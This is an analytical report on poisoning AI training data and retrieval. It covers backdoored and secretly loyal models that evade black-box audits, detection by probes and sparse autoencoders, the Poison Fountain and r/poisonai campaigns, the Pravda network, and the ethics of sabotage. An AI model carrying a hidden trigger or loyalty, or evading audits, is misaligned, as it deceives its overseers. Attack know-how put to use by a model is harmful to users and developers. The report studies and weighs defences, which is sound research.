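Ruling out retrieval is useful, but the rest of the argument is inference from the model's answers. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine R1's training data or compare R1 with a version trained without the repository. They do not report how often the request worked, or whether similar requests unrelated to Pliny worked as well. If R1's restrictions were weak in general, the request might have succeeded without the repository. R1 could also have learned about Pliny's jailbreaks from the many online discussions of them. The six-month gap does not distinguish between these explanations, since other text published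 in mid-2024 could have reached the model on the same schedule.

The case also may not count as data poisoning, which requires an intention to change the model. Pliny the Liberator published the jailbreaks openly for people to use. Figueroa and Pliny call the result poisoning and explain how an attacker could hide such text, but do not say that Pliny set up the repository to corrupt R1. A developer that collects public code with little filtering could have picked up the jailbreaks by accident.

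Banerjee and Aarne present the case as an established attack, but they cite this same article, so their account adds no independent evidence. DeepSeek could help settle this by searching its training data for the repository. The claim is plausible but unproven until someone does that or trains matching models with and without the texts.

### Finding a backdoor

Developers can look for a backdoor by testing how a model behaves or by inspecting its internal workings. Behavioural tests need no access to the weights, so customers and outside auditors can also run them. But these tests can easily miss a backdoor if the tester does not know its trigger. Ordinary testing would not have caught the poisoned agents built by Hu and colleagues. They never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of harmless tasks, and their benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of those of clean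 models.

Trying prompts at random does not help much in finding backdoors. The trading firm Jane Street ran a contest to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes an automated assistant that sent the models a wide range of prompts but did not find the triggers. The contest also shows that very large models can carry backdoors. But the organisers had full control of the models and reportedly used 20,000 hours of chip time for the training, so the contest does not show how many web pages an outsider would need to plant a backdoor.

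In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested behavioural methods more systematically. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. They tried five ways to make the models reveal this, including direct questions and prompts that began the model's answer for it. Auditors who knew only that a secret loyalty might exist found nothing, as did those who also knew when it would appear. Once auditors knew the politician's name, the methods worked in 0% to 17% of attempts. An automated auditing tool did little better. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, but the failures were consistent across all models.

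People with access to a model's weights can also look for backdoors in its activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weighting so that the total is, for example, high when the model is about to misbehave and low when it is not. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used such probes to detect backdoors of the kind Hubinger's team had planted. Lamerton and Roger point out that nobody yet knows whether probes would also catch a model that an attacker had trained to evade them.

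Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then look for features that have no innocent explanation. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained models with hidden objectives and asked other teams to find those objectives. Sparse autoencoders could uncover them, while direct questioning failed every time under realistic conditions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running both behavioural and internal tests at every checkpoint, but warn that fully inspecting a frontier model would take a lot of computing power.

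Checking the data also helps. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of their training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These samples are tiny, but even one correct warning could prompt an investigation. However, some published poisoning attacks have escaped data filters.

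Souly and colleagues think defenders have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison first. Developers can examine the data and the model afterwards, using methods the attacker may not have foreseen. They can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes planting several known triggers in a model and training them out again, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. This is an idea for an experiment, not yet a working defence.

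If a backdoor gets through all of this, developers can still block the harm it would do. Whatever the trigger, an agent has to act to cause damage, so Hu and colleagues suggest screening its commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. The screening system in *SilentCall* caught every hidden call in its test. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless calls and added a delay of about half a second per call. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work, since an attacker is less likely to have compromised them all.

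### Secret loyalties as a forecast risk

Models with secret loyalties are, for now, mainly a worry about future systems. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that such a loyalty could become catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. A loyal model that did most of a developer's research could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to create such a model. Some expect it to take much more data than a simple backdoor, because the model has to act in someone's interests in situations the attacker did not foresee. Others reply that a capable model has already learned who the major governments and companies are and what they want, so training only has to connect that information to its behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoned web text could do this.

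The best evidence so far favours the first view. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 training conversations to make a narrow loyalty appear in roughly 70% of the situations meant to set it off. With the same training method, a model learned to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger 100% of the time from fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty was also much simpler than the kind Forethought fears, because the model did not plan or try to influence its successors. However, the largest model Lamerton and Roger used had 32 billion parameters, and more capable models may need less training. They also chose all the fine-tuning data, which an outsider posting text on the web cannot do.

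## Whether poisoning can make a model worse at everything

Campaigns such as Poison Fountain aim to make models worse in general, which probably takes far more text than the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor. Clean data hardly competes with a backdoor that has a rare trigger, but text meant to cause general degradation has to outweigh what the model learns from clean data.

### Competing with clean data

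During pretraining, a model learns to give each possible next word a probability close to how often that word comes next in the training data. Suppose the data completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 10,000 times, and someone adds 250 documents that name another city. A model that matched the data exactly would give the other city a probability of 250 in 10,250, or about 2.4%, and would still normally answer "Paris". If the 250 documents instead put gibberish after a phrase that appears nowhere else, the model has no clean examples of what follows that phrase and will usually follow it with gibberish.

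Real models also generalise from similar sentences, so these numbers are only a rough illustration. But they fit the results of Yiming Zhang and colleagues' 2024 pretraining experiments. Without the trigger, models with the gibberish backdoor produced no more gibberish than clean models, at every size from 600 million to 7 billion parameters. To make the same models worse at everything, the researchers would have had to contradict the clean text on grammar, arithmetic, law and every other subject, and the amount of clean text on each grows with the dataset.

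### The Kearns and Li limit

Computer scientists studied how much corruption a learning program can withstand long before large language models existed. In the setting of Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a program receives labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate, and has to find a rule for labelling new ones. An adversary controls a fraction β of the examples and can put anything there. The adversary also knows the right answers, can see the program's internal state and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no program can guarantee an error rate below ε once β reaches

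ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 5%, that is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8% of the examples.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the formula comes from. Imagine two possible rules that disagree about only one kind of email, which makes up a fraction ε of all mail. Clean examples of that kind arrive at a rate of (1 − β)ε, with the right label. The adversary spends the whole budget on the same kind of email with the wrong label, which adds examples at a rate of β. The program cannot tell which rule is right when the two rates are equal:

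β = (1 − β)ε, and therefore β = ε / (1 + ε)

More data does not help, because the right and wrong labels keep arriving in equal numbers. If the program picks the wrong rule, it mislabels every email of that kind, and its error rate is ε.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the theorem for any ε below one half. The limit assumes that the program commits to one answer for each kind of email. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), Blanc showed that a program can halve the error if it may answer at random in doubtful cases. By Blanc's formula, such a program could keep its error to 5% until the adversary controlled about 9.1% of the examples. Accidental errors are much less harmful than malicious ones. If labels flip at random, programs can learn some kinds of rule even when nearly half the labels are wrong.

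The Kearns and Li limit is a worst-case result about classification, so it does not imply that a language model fails once 4.8% of its data is poisoned, or that it is safe at 4%. A language model spreads probability over many thousands of possible next tokens, several of which may be acceptable. People who post false text online also know far less than the adversary in the theorem.

The theory shows that, for an ideal classifier, the damage is roughly proportional to the adversary's share of the data, β. The best fixed rule has an error of about β / (1 − β), so poisoning 0.001% of the examples forces an error of only about 0.001%. Backdoors are consistent with this because the theory averages errors over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger.

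### Random noise and low-quality text

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, measured how meaningless text affects a real language model. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 124 million parameters on web text mixed with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. They then measured the loss on clean text (the natural logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better). The loss rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. In a version with 774 million parameters, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 and the perplexity from 16.8 to 16.9.

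Their explanation is that noise and ordinary text share almost no contexts. The model can tell from the preceding tokens which of the two it is reading, so what it learns about one barely affects what it learns about the other. They think this also helps explain how one model can learn several languages.

The models trained with 20% noise also did as well as the clean one on four text-classification tests. A different kind of noise raised the loss less, but lowered average accuracy on those tests by 1.4 percentage points when the researchers added a simple classifier to the model. With a slightly more complex classifier, accuracy did not fall. Loss therefore does not perfectly predict usefulness, although the effect was small and inconsistent.

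Heavy noise can do more serious harm by making training diverge, meaning the loss climbs and stays high. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Qizhen Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each set-up 20 times with different random seeds. No run on clean data diverged. A model with 540 million parameters diverged in no runs with 30% noise and in every run with 70%. Larger models diverged more often, especially those with many layers. In the most extreme case, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

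These results are the best evidence that bad data could ruin a whole training run. They also qualify the findings of Ru and colleagues, who saw no divergence but tested a narrower range of noise. But the models lacked a known stabilising technique, which rescales some of the numbers inside the model. When the researchers added it, no run diverged, even with 70% noise. Cleaning the data worked better still, because noise raised the loss on clean text even in stable runs.

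Low-quality text does less harm than people often assume. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added junk to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. The junk included random strings and real pages with the words shuffled, and the most extreme mixture had eight times as much junk as ordinary text. Models with 15 million parameters did worse on the mixtures than on the sample alone, but the gap narrowed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on most of the shuffled mixtures slightly outperformed the model trained without junk. The researchers suggest that models can still learn from shuffled pages which words tend to occur together.

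However, those models needed a lot of extra training. If a fraction β of the tokens is useless junk, the developer has to train on 1 / (1 − β) times as many tokens to cover the same useful text. With 5% junk, that means 5.3% more tokens, and with 20% junk, 25% more. Junk that does not destabilise training therefore mainly adds to the developer's costs.

Mohri and colleagues also found that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered web text beat all five of the filters they tried. But they estimate that reaching that point with a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, so filtering is still worthwhile for now. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model of 2.7 billion parameters that did worst when its developers trained it on text their filters had rejected,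 although it still learned something. According to *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), adverts and repetitive listings are poor training data because they contain little that a model can apply elsewhere.

An attacker would also need a very large amount of text. Five percent of JoyAI-LLM Flash's 20.7 trillion training tokens is about a trillion tokens, or more than 600 million documents of the length used in the 250-document experiment. The FineWeb filters kept only about 443 million documents from two whole crawls of the web. If the GPT-2 results carried over, an attacker who got a trillion tokens of random text past the filters would raise the model's loss by about 0.2%.

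### False statements

False statements are more dangerous than noise because they appear in the same contexts as true ones. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France from enough documents containing that claim, although they did not test this. They did measure how often ordinary web pages contradict the right answers to exam questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. A false claim on a well-covered subject is therefore already heavily outnumbered.

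Attackers are more likely to succeed if they target a narrow subject. Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained models to favor certain products and to get certain factual comparisons wrong, using false conversations that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The effect needed no trigger and survived post-training. One model with 7 billion parameters gave users the false answer that Texas is smaller than California. But the researchers had written many versions of the same few comparisons, and the result does not show that the models became worse at geography in general.

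The best-known experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), covers the whole field of medicine. Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of the Pile, an open training dataset, with false medical articles written by an AI model. They chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that models trained on the altered data gave more harmful answers on both the targeted topics and other medical subjects. Even when false text made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information.

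The 7% figure is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate, since every model makes some mistakes. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives a more useful comparison, a 4.8% increase in harmful content after researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. This increase is modest for the model overall but serious for a patient who receives the wrong advice.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. This is worrying for hospitals, because a model can pass the usual tests and still give dangerous answers. It is also evidence against general degradation, since the models kept the medical knowledge those benchmarks measure. The harm spread beyond the targeted topics, but the published accounts describe it only within medicine.

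Hospitals can also check a model's answers without knowing whether anyone has poisoned it. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes a system that compares answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, the system caught 91.9% of the harmful content the poisoned models produced.

### Why developers tend to notice broad damage

Engineers can detect damage to most of a model's abilities with almost any general test. They track the loss throughout training, on both the training data and held-out clean text, so they can spot a diverging run within hours or days. Qizhen Zhang and colleagues also took internal measurements 5% of the way through training, which helped distinguish problems caused by noisy data from those caused by an excessive learning rate.

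Benchmarks are a second check, and comparison with the developer's previous model is a third. Developers expect a new model to be better than the last one, so if it scores worse on mathematics, coding and general knowledge at once, they have good reason to investigate before releasing it.

Many developers also train small models on samples of their data before an expensive run. One such comparison, in *From Data to Device*, exposed the poor quality of the rejected text. But small trials can mislead in both directions. Mohri and colleagues found that junk data that impaired small models did little harm to larger ones, so a trial might raise a false alarm. Qizhen Zhang and colleagues found the opposite problem with noise, which left small models stable but made larger ones diverge.

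Small losses are harder to see. Suppose two equally good models each answer about 80% of questions correctly on separate tests of 1,000 questions. Their scores could easily differ by chance by as much as

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. With 100,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about a third of a point. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows it further. Loss is a finer measure because it averages over millions of tokens, but a frontier developer has no clean copy of the same model to compare it with. Engineers have to rely on forecasts from smaller runs, and they would miss a 0.2% rise if those forecasts were less accurate than that.

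The experiments support Banerjee and Aarne's view that routine testing will catch most sabotage if the damage is broad and large. They give less reason to expect that testing will catch damage confined to a single field, such as medicine, or a loss small enough to fall within the normal variation between models.

### What recovery would cost

The delay from going back to a clean checkpoint has two parts:

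delay = training since the last clean checkpoint + time spent finding the cause

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a training run takes 100 days and costs $1 billion, or $10 million a day. Engineers need five days to find the cause, and the developer also pays for the chips during those days.

| Bad text enters | Engineers notice | Training to repeat | Total delay | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
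| Day 60 | Day 62 | 2 days | 7 days | $70 million |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 days | 35 days | $350 million |
| From the start | Day 100 | 100 days | 105 days | $1.05 billion |

The speed of detection matters most. The first two cases involve the same bad text, but the loss is five times as large in the one where engineers notice it four weeks later. The last case is plausible because developers usually mix their sources, so poisoned web pages would probably be spread through the data from the beginning, leaving no checkpoint entirely clean.

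Even then, the developer may not need to start again. If the bad text is mostly noise, the developer can clean the remaining data and train for a little longer. In this example, making up for 5% useless text would take about 5.3 extra days and cost about $53 million. Ru and colleagues found that the small gap between their models trained on noisy and clean data narrowed further once both had trained on the same amount of clean text.

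Extra training might not correct false information a model has learned so easily. TechSpot reports that neither better prompts nor further training on instructions repaired the medical models. The developer might need to retrain the model without the false text, or add a checking system like the one at NYU Langone. If users discover the problem after release, the developer could return them to the previous model in the meantime, which would limit the harm but lose any improvements in the new model.

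### Whether small losses could add up

A patient attacker would find it difficult to degrade one model through many harms that are each too small to notice. If ten separate campaigns each raised the model's loss by 0.2%, engineers might not find any of the causes, but they would measure the combined rise of about 2%, twice what Ru and colleagues saw with 20% noise. If each campaign needed 5% of the data to have that effect, the ten together would make up half of the dataset.

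False statements about a single subject need less text, but the total grows with the number of subjects. If each took 0.001% of the data, a thousand subjects would take 1%, or about 207 billion tokens in a dataset the size of JoyAI-LLM Flash's. Errors on so many subjects would also be more likely to appear in broad tests of factual knowledge than errors in one area of medicine.

Losses could build up less noticeably from one model to the next. If each new model were 1% worse than it would have been with clean data, and passed that damage on to its successor, the shortfall after five models would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Each model might still beat the one before it, because better methods and more computing power would hide the loss. Comparing the model with a rival's could reveal the gap, but not if both companies had trained on the same bad text.

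Whether small poisoning campaigns could add up over time depends on damage carrying over from one model to the next, which is possible but unproven. Old web pages can stay in a developer's collection for years, and developers use earlier models to write training data for later ones. But developers also improve their filters and replace old data, so a later model might lose the damage instead of adding to it. The experiments on noise and misinformation did not combine several small campaigns or follow damage through successive models.

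Researchers could test the idea by training matched sets of models on clean data, on each small dose of bad text separately, and on all the doses together. They would need several model sizes, and many random seeds because identical set-ups can give different results by chance. They would also have to post-train the models and measure performance on real tasks as well as benchmarks. To test whether damage accumulates, they would then use each model to help produce the next one's training data. A separate team that did not know which models were poisoned could apply a developer's usual checks. The results would support the idea if the combined damage were substantial and that team missed it.

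Evidence from a real model would have to come from its developer, who would need to trace a shortfall in quality to planted text and then show that a matching training run without that text produced a better model. A disappointing benchmark score would not be enough, because models fall short for many ordinary reasons.

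## Public campaigns to poison AI systems

People who want to spoil AI training data mostly work in public, because they need others to join in. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts written in 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026, and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI. Nightshade and Glaze, two tools that artists use to alter their own pictures, came up 465 and 446 times. Only 151 posts, or 4.6%, were about other kinds of data poisoning, and Poison Fountain had 64 mentions.

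### Tools for artists

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, many of them copied from the web without the artist's permission. Some can then imitate a living artist's style on request. A team at the University of Chicago responded with two free tools, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Both change an image's pixels in ways that people barely notice. Artists use Glaze to stop models from copying their style and Nightshade to damage models that train on their pictures. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might produce cats when a user asks for a dog.

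*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool as a last defence against companies that ignore requests not to copy an artist's work. Zhang and colleagues cite its main result, that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator. So few were enough because even a vast image collection contains relatively few clean pictures of any one subject. When the researchers poisoned many subjects at once, the whole model degraded and could no longer produce meaningful images, but they controlled the training data in these experiments.

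People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but the downloads do not show that anyone used it to alter a picture, or that an altered picture reached a developer's training set.

Other researchers soon found ways to undo the protection. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested Glaze and similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, and found that simple image processing, such as enlarging a picture, could defeat them. As Wilkowski (2026) summarises their explanation in *AI poisoning*, artists must choose one form of protection before they publish, while anyone who wants to copy their style can try one method after another. The researchers concluded that the tools give artists a false sense of security.

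That study was about copying a particular artist's style. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) covers Nightshade directly and describes a program that recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the changes. A developer with such a program could clean the pictures and train on them after all, which would defeat the artist's purpose. But a developer that threw the pictures away would be giving many artists what they wanted, so Nightshade can still protect their work even when it fails to sabotage a model.

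Zhang and colleagues found scepticism in 77% of the Reddit discussions that mentioned Nightshade. In communities that support AI, 14 posts criticised image-altering tools, and six questioned whether the tools work. None objected in principle to artists using them, and two said artists were free to do so.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a web service with a more hostile purpose, generates faulty text and code that website owners can pass on to AI crawlers. Futurism reported its launch in January 2026, but Zhang and colleagues date the tool to December 2025. Its website includes the statement "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that the technology threatens humanity.

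The people behind Poison Fountain are anonymous. One of them told The Register, the technology news site that broke the story, that members work for major American AI companies. The Register also heard that five people were taking part but could not verify this. The claim about their employers attracted attention because insiders would know what developers filter out. However, setting up such a service on the open web does not require inside knowledge, and nothing published about Poison Fountain shows that its makers have any.

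The same source explained why the group had not simply campaigned for regulation. AI has already spread around the world, the source said, so there is no way to stop its advance and "what's left is weapons".

The service mainly produces material that looks like ordinary programming work. In a sample of 50 text documents, Zhang and colleagues classed 41 as technical documentation and seven as news. Their reviewers found broken logic in 56.7% of the code documents they checked, and 57.9% misused a real programming interface. Of the text documents, 41.8% stated an invented fact, such as the name of a nonexistent baseball team. The reviewers found no errors in almost a third of the documents, so counting all the text the service sends out would overestimate the amount of poison.

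Supporters aim to serve crawlers one terabyte a day by the end of 2026. At about four bytes per token, that would be 250 billion tokens a day, or 1.2% of all the text used to train JoyAI-LLM Flash. But between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed, ten of code and four of text. Zhang and colleagues also checked a website where someone else had installed the service, and found no record of it in the archive.

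They may have missed many documents, because they could check only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. They examined 45 Reddit discussions that mention Poison Fountain, and in 12 of them someone claimed to have deployed a tool. Other programmers have built software that relays the service's output, and one tool packages faulty code and uploads it to GitHub. The real total could therefore be many times larger than 14 documents and still be negligible compared with a training set of trillions of tokens.

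No published study appears to have measured Poison Fountain's effect on a released model. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on its output, so even its effect on a small experimental model is unknown. The campaign had been running for a few months when OpenAI stopped collecting pages for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has not said whether the training data included any of the material. If it did, post-training that rewards working code may have corrected errors the model learned from the faulty examples.

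The campaign's followers disagree about whether it will work. In 11 of 43 Reddit discussions with testable claims about poisoning tools and crawler traps, participants said the output gets past developers' filters, while in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

### The Reddit communities

Poison Fountain's developer created r/PoisonFountain in February 2026 to announce the service and help people install it. By mid-June it had 306 posts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author and 22.9% of the comments, and announced 11 new versions of the generator. Claims that the service works appeared in 39.5% of discussions, and scepticism in 16.3%. The community is closer to one developer's project with an audience than to a mass movement. That makes it fragile, but one person can still keep the service running for every site that uses it.

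The other community, r/poisonai, is much larger and mostly a joke. Its members post absurd false news, which they present as accurate and trusted information, hoping that AI systems will repeat it. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says that the community began in January 2026 and has 45,000 subscribers. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported 46,000. The article calls the community r/poison, but a statement from Reddit that it quotes refers to r/poisonai. Subscribers include people who only read the jokes, so neither figure measures how many are trying to affect AI.

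Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai "because it is clearly satire". Reddit's rules do forbid AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, and it says it uses language models to detect coordinated fake activity. Most human readers recognise an absurd headline as a joke, but Poison Fountain's faulty code can look normal to a programmer who does not test it.

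### False answers from false web pages

The best-publicised successes of AI poisoning did not involve training. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a championship he had invented and put himself first. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain as reporting that within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the ranking, but that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

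The chatbots must have found the page through retrieval, despite the title of Schneier's post, because one day is far too short for a page to reach a newly trained model. Their answers also changed with the page. Some had suggested that the ranking might be a joke, but after Germain added a line denying that it was satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. After news sites covered the stunt, one of Schneier's readers asked the chatbot Grok about it, and Grok described the page as deliberately fake. A chatbot can give a better answer as soon as it finds better pages, without retraining.

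Germain had picked a subject on which no honest pages existed, but false stories can also enter AI answers on widely covered subjects. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, showed users the false claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, where members had invented the deaths of Trump and Vice President JD Vance. A site called WKNA49 then published it as news. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited that article alongside an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide says the system also drew on Reddit.

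DuckDuckGo said that its system had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and promised further changes. The invented death was dated 7 June and the false answer appeared later that month, so retrieval is again the only plausible explanation. Honest reporting on the president was easy to find, which means the system failed to separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. The one example AdNews gives of such campaigns "lobotomising" AI systems is this search summary, which DuckDuckGo corrected.

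Controlled tests show the same weakness. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a Cornell study in which researchers added promotional sentences to copies of Reddit comments before an AI system retrieved them. The additions changed both the recommendations in the answers and the sources cited. The researchers used a simulation because they considered it unethical to put false material on the live web. They tested what a model does with a page it has already retrieved and did not measure how often a search would find a planted comment.

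Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies trying to get their brands into AI answers are doing much the same thing as poisoning groups. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve how their systems judge web pages, regardless of the protest campaigns.

### The Pravda network

Russian propagandists have attempted something similar on a far larger scale, though to subvert AI models rather than sabotage them. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), says that the network almost certainly exists to influence what language models tell people. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this "LLM grooming".

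NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Some of its questions assumed the claims were true or asked for help spreading them, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users would see such claims.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. Such references were most common on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They argue that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and that the Pravda network had not manipulated the models.

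The two explanations are partly compatible, because a propagandist can deliberately publish on subjects that few other sources cover. But they call for different remedies. If the problem is a lack of good sources, more reporting on neglected subjects would help, as would chatbots that tell users when they have found nothing reliable. Developers can also block known Pravda sites from retrieval, although they would have to keep adding new ones.

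Neither audit could show whether the network had affected training. DFRLab looked for evidence in Common Crawl, which contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl holds about two billion pages, so even if all the articles had been in one crawl, they would have made up 0.002% of it. DFRLab still expects the articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible for a narrow subject with few other sources, but DFRLab did not measure it.

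It could not test the network's effect directly because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. Instead, it gave the model the opening of older articles to see whether it would continue them. The results were mixed:

- The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article, which falsely described American biological laboratories in Ukraine, appeared at least 17 times in Common Crawl in 2023.
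- It also reproduced a Chinese state broadcaster's press release almost word for word.
- It reproduced nothing from the main site of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

The RT result is good evidence that propaganda can get into a large model's training data and stay there, but the Doppelgänger result shows that a large presence in the archive does not guarantee this. A model that has memorised a false story may also still reject its claims when a user asks about the subject. In small-scale experiments, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that planted claims shifted models' preferences, but much of the effect faded after post-training, especially in larger models.

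DFRLab says that only a full retraining can repair a model that has absorbed such material. That is probably too pessimistic, given how much post-training weakened the planted preferences. Its advice to check archives for known propaganda before training is still sound, and doing so costs less than retraining. DFRLab thinks makers of downloadable models are the most exposed, because they rely more on public archives and tend to filter them less carefully.

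### The argument over purpose

Supporters of poisoning have different aims. Poison Fountain's founders see AI as a threat to the human species and want to damage it wherever they can. Many artists and website owners would be content if companies asked permission and paid. An argument that justifies one of these aims may not justify the other.

The case for poisoning as protest draws on the history of resistance. *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), Stuff's republication of an essay from The Conversation, compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up a bus seat and to workers who broke farm machinery or put salt in hotel sugar bowls. Parks broke an unjust law openly and was arrested for it, as is usual in civil disobedience. The workers covertly damaged their employers' business, which is sabotage. Anonymous people who send disguised errors to crawlers are more like the workers. That does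 not settle whether they are right, but they cannot claim the moral standing of someone who accepted the consequences in public.

The media researcher Thomson defends poisoning on narrower grounds, as a response to a violation of artists' and users' moral rights. On this view, poisoning is like protesters wearing patterned make-up to confuse facial recognition cameras. The argument is persuasive for Nightshade, because artists alter only their own pictures and a company can avoid the harm by not training on them. It applies less well to false stories about a president's death, which mislead people who have never copied anyone's work.

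Some supporters hope that poisoning will deter companies from taking web content without paying. A programmer known as Aaron, who built the crawler trap Nepenthes, told Ars Technica (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*) that every page a crawler takes from the trap costs the crawler's owner money and provides nothing useful. Aaron thinks that enough resistance might push companies to ask permission or pay more creators. Critics object that the traps waste electricity. Aaron replies that AI companies already use an enormous amount, and that wider resistance might slow investment enough to save some of it.

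The traps can waste a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues sent their own crawler into an ordinary site and a trap similar to Nepenthes. It finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests. But a developer can limit the wasted time by capping how many pages its crawler takes from one site.

Deterrence also requires a way for companies to avoid the penalty. A trap that catches only crawlers that ignore a site's rules gives companies a reason to obey them. If a campaign is meant to damage every AI system, asking permission would not end the attack, so companies have a reason to build better filters instead. Owners who only want to keep their work out of training can block crawlers without publishing anything false, and more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had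 chosen to do so by July 2025. Supporters of poisoning answer that some crawlers ignore a site's rules or disguise themselves.

People who fear AI itself mainly argue that worse models would slow the technology, and that even a temporary slowdown would give governments time to catch up. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, similarly criticises the tendency to treat any pause that cannot last forever as worthless. But Grace is defending measures such as persuading researchers and funders, agreeing on precautions and regulating the supply of computing power, and complains that people hear "slow down" and think of sabotage. No one has shown that poisoning has delayed any model. Wilkowski doubts that scattered attacks can achieve much, because companies repair the particular system that someone has fooled while the overall quality of AI, which is what threatens creative workers,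 keeps rising.

Critics also say that poisoning harms the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the large AI companies filter their data heavily, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often use systems built on narrower data with fewer checks. A campaign against ChatGPT might corrupt a medical assistant and leave ChatGPT unharmed. Some supporters reply that people trust AI too much, and that visible failures will teach them caution. That argument works for a story about rabies, which most readers would question, but not for a subtle error in medical advice or banking software. Companies are responsible for checking what they train on and sell, as supporters can point out, but someone who knowingly plants an error shares responsibility for its effects.

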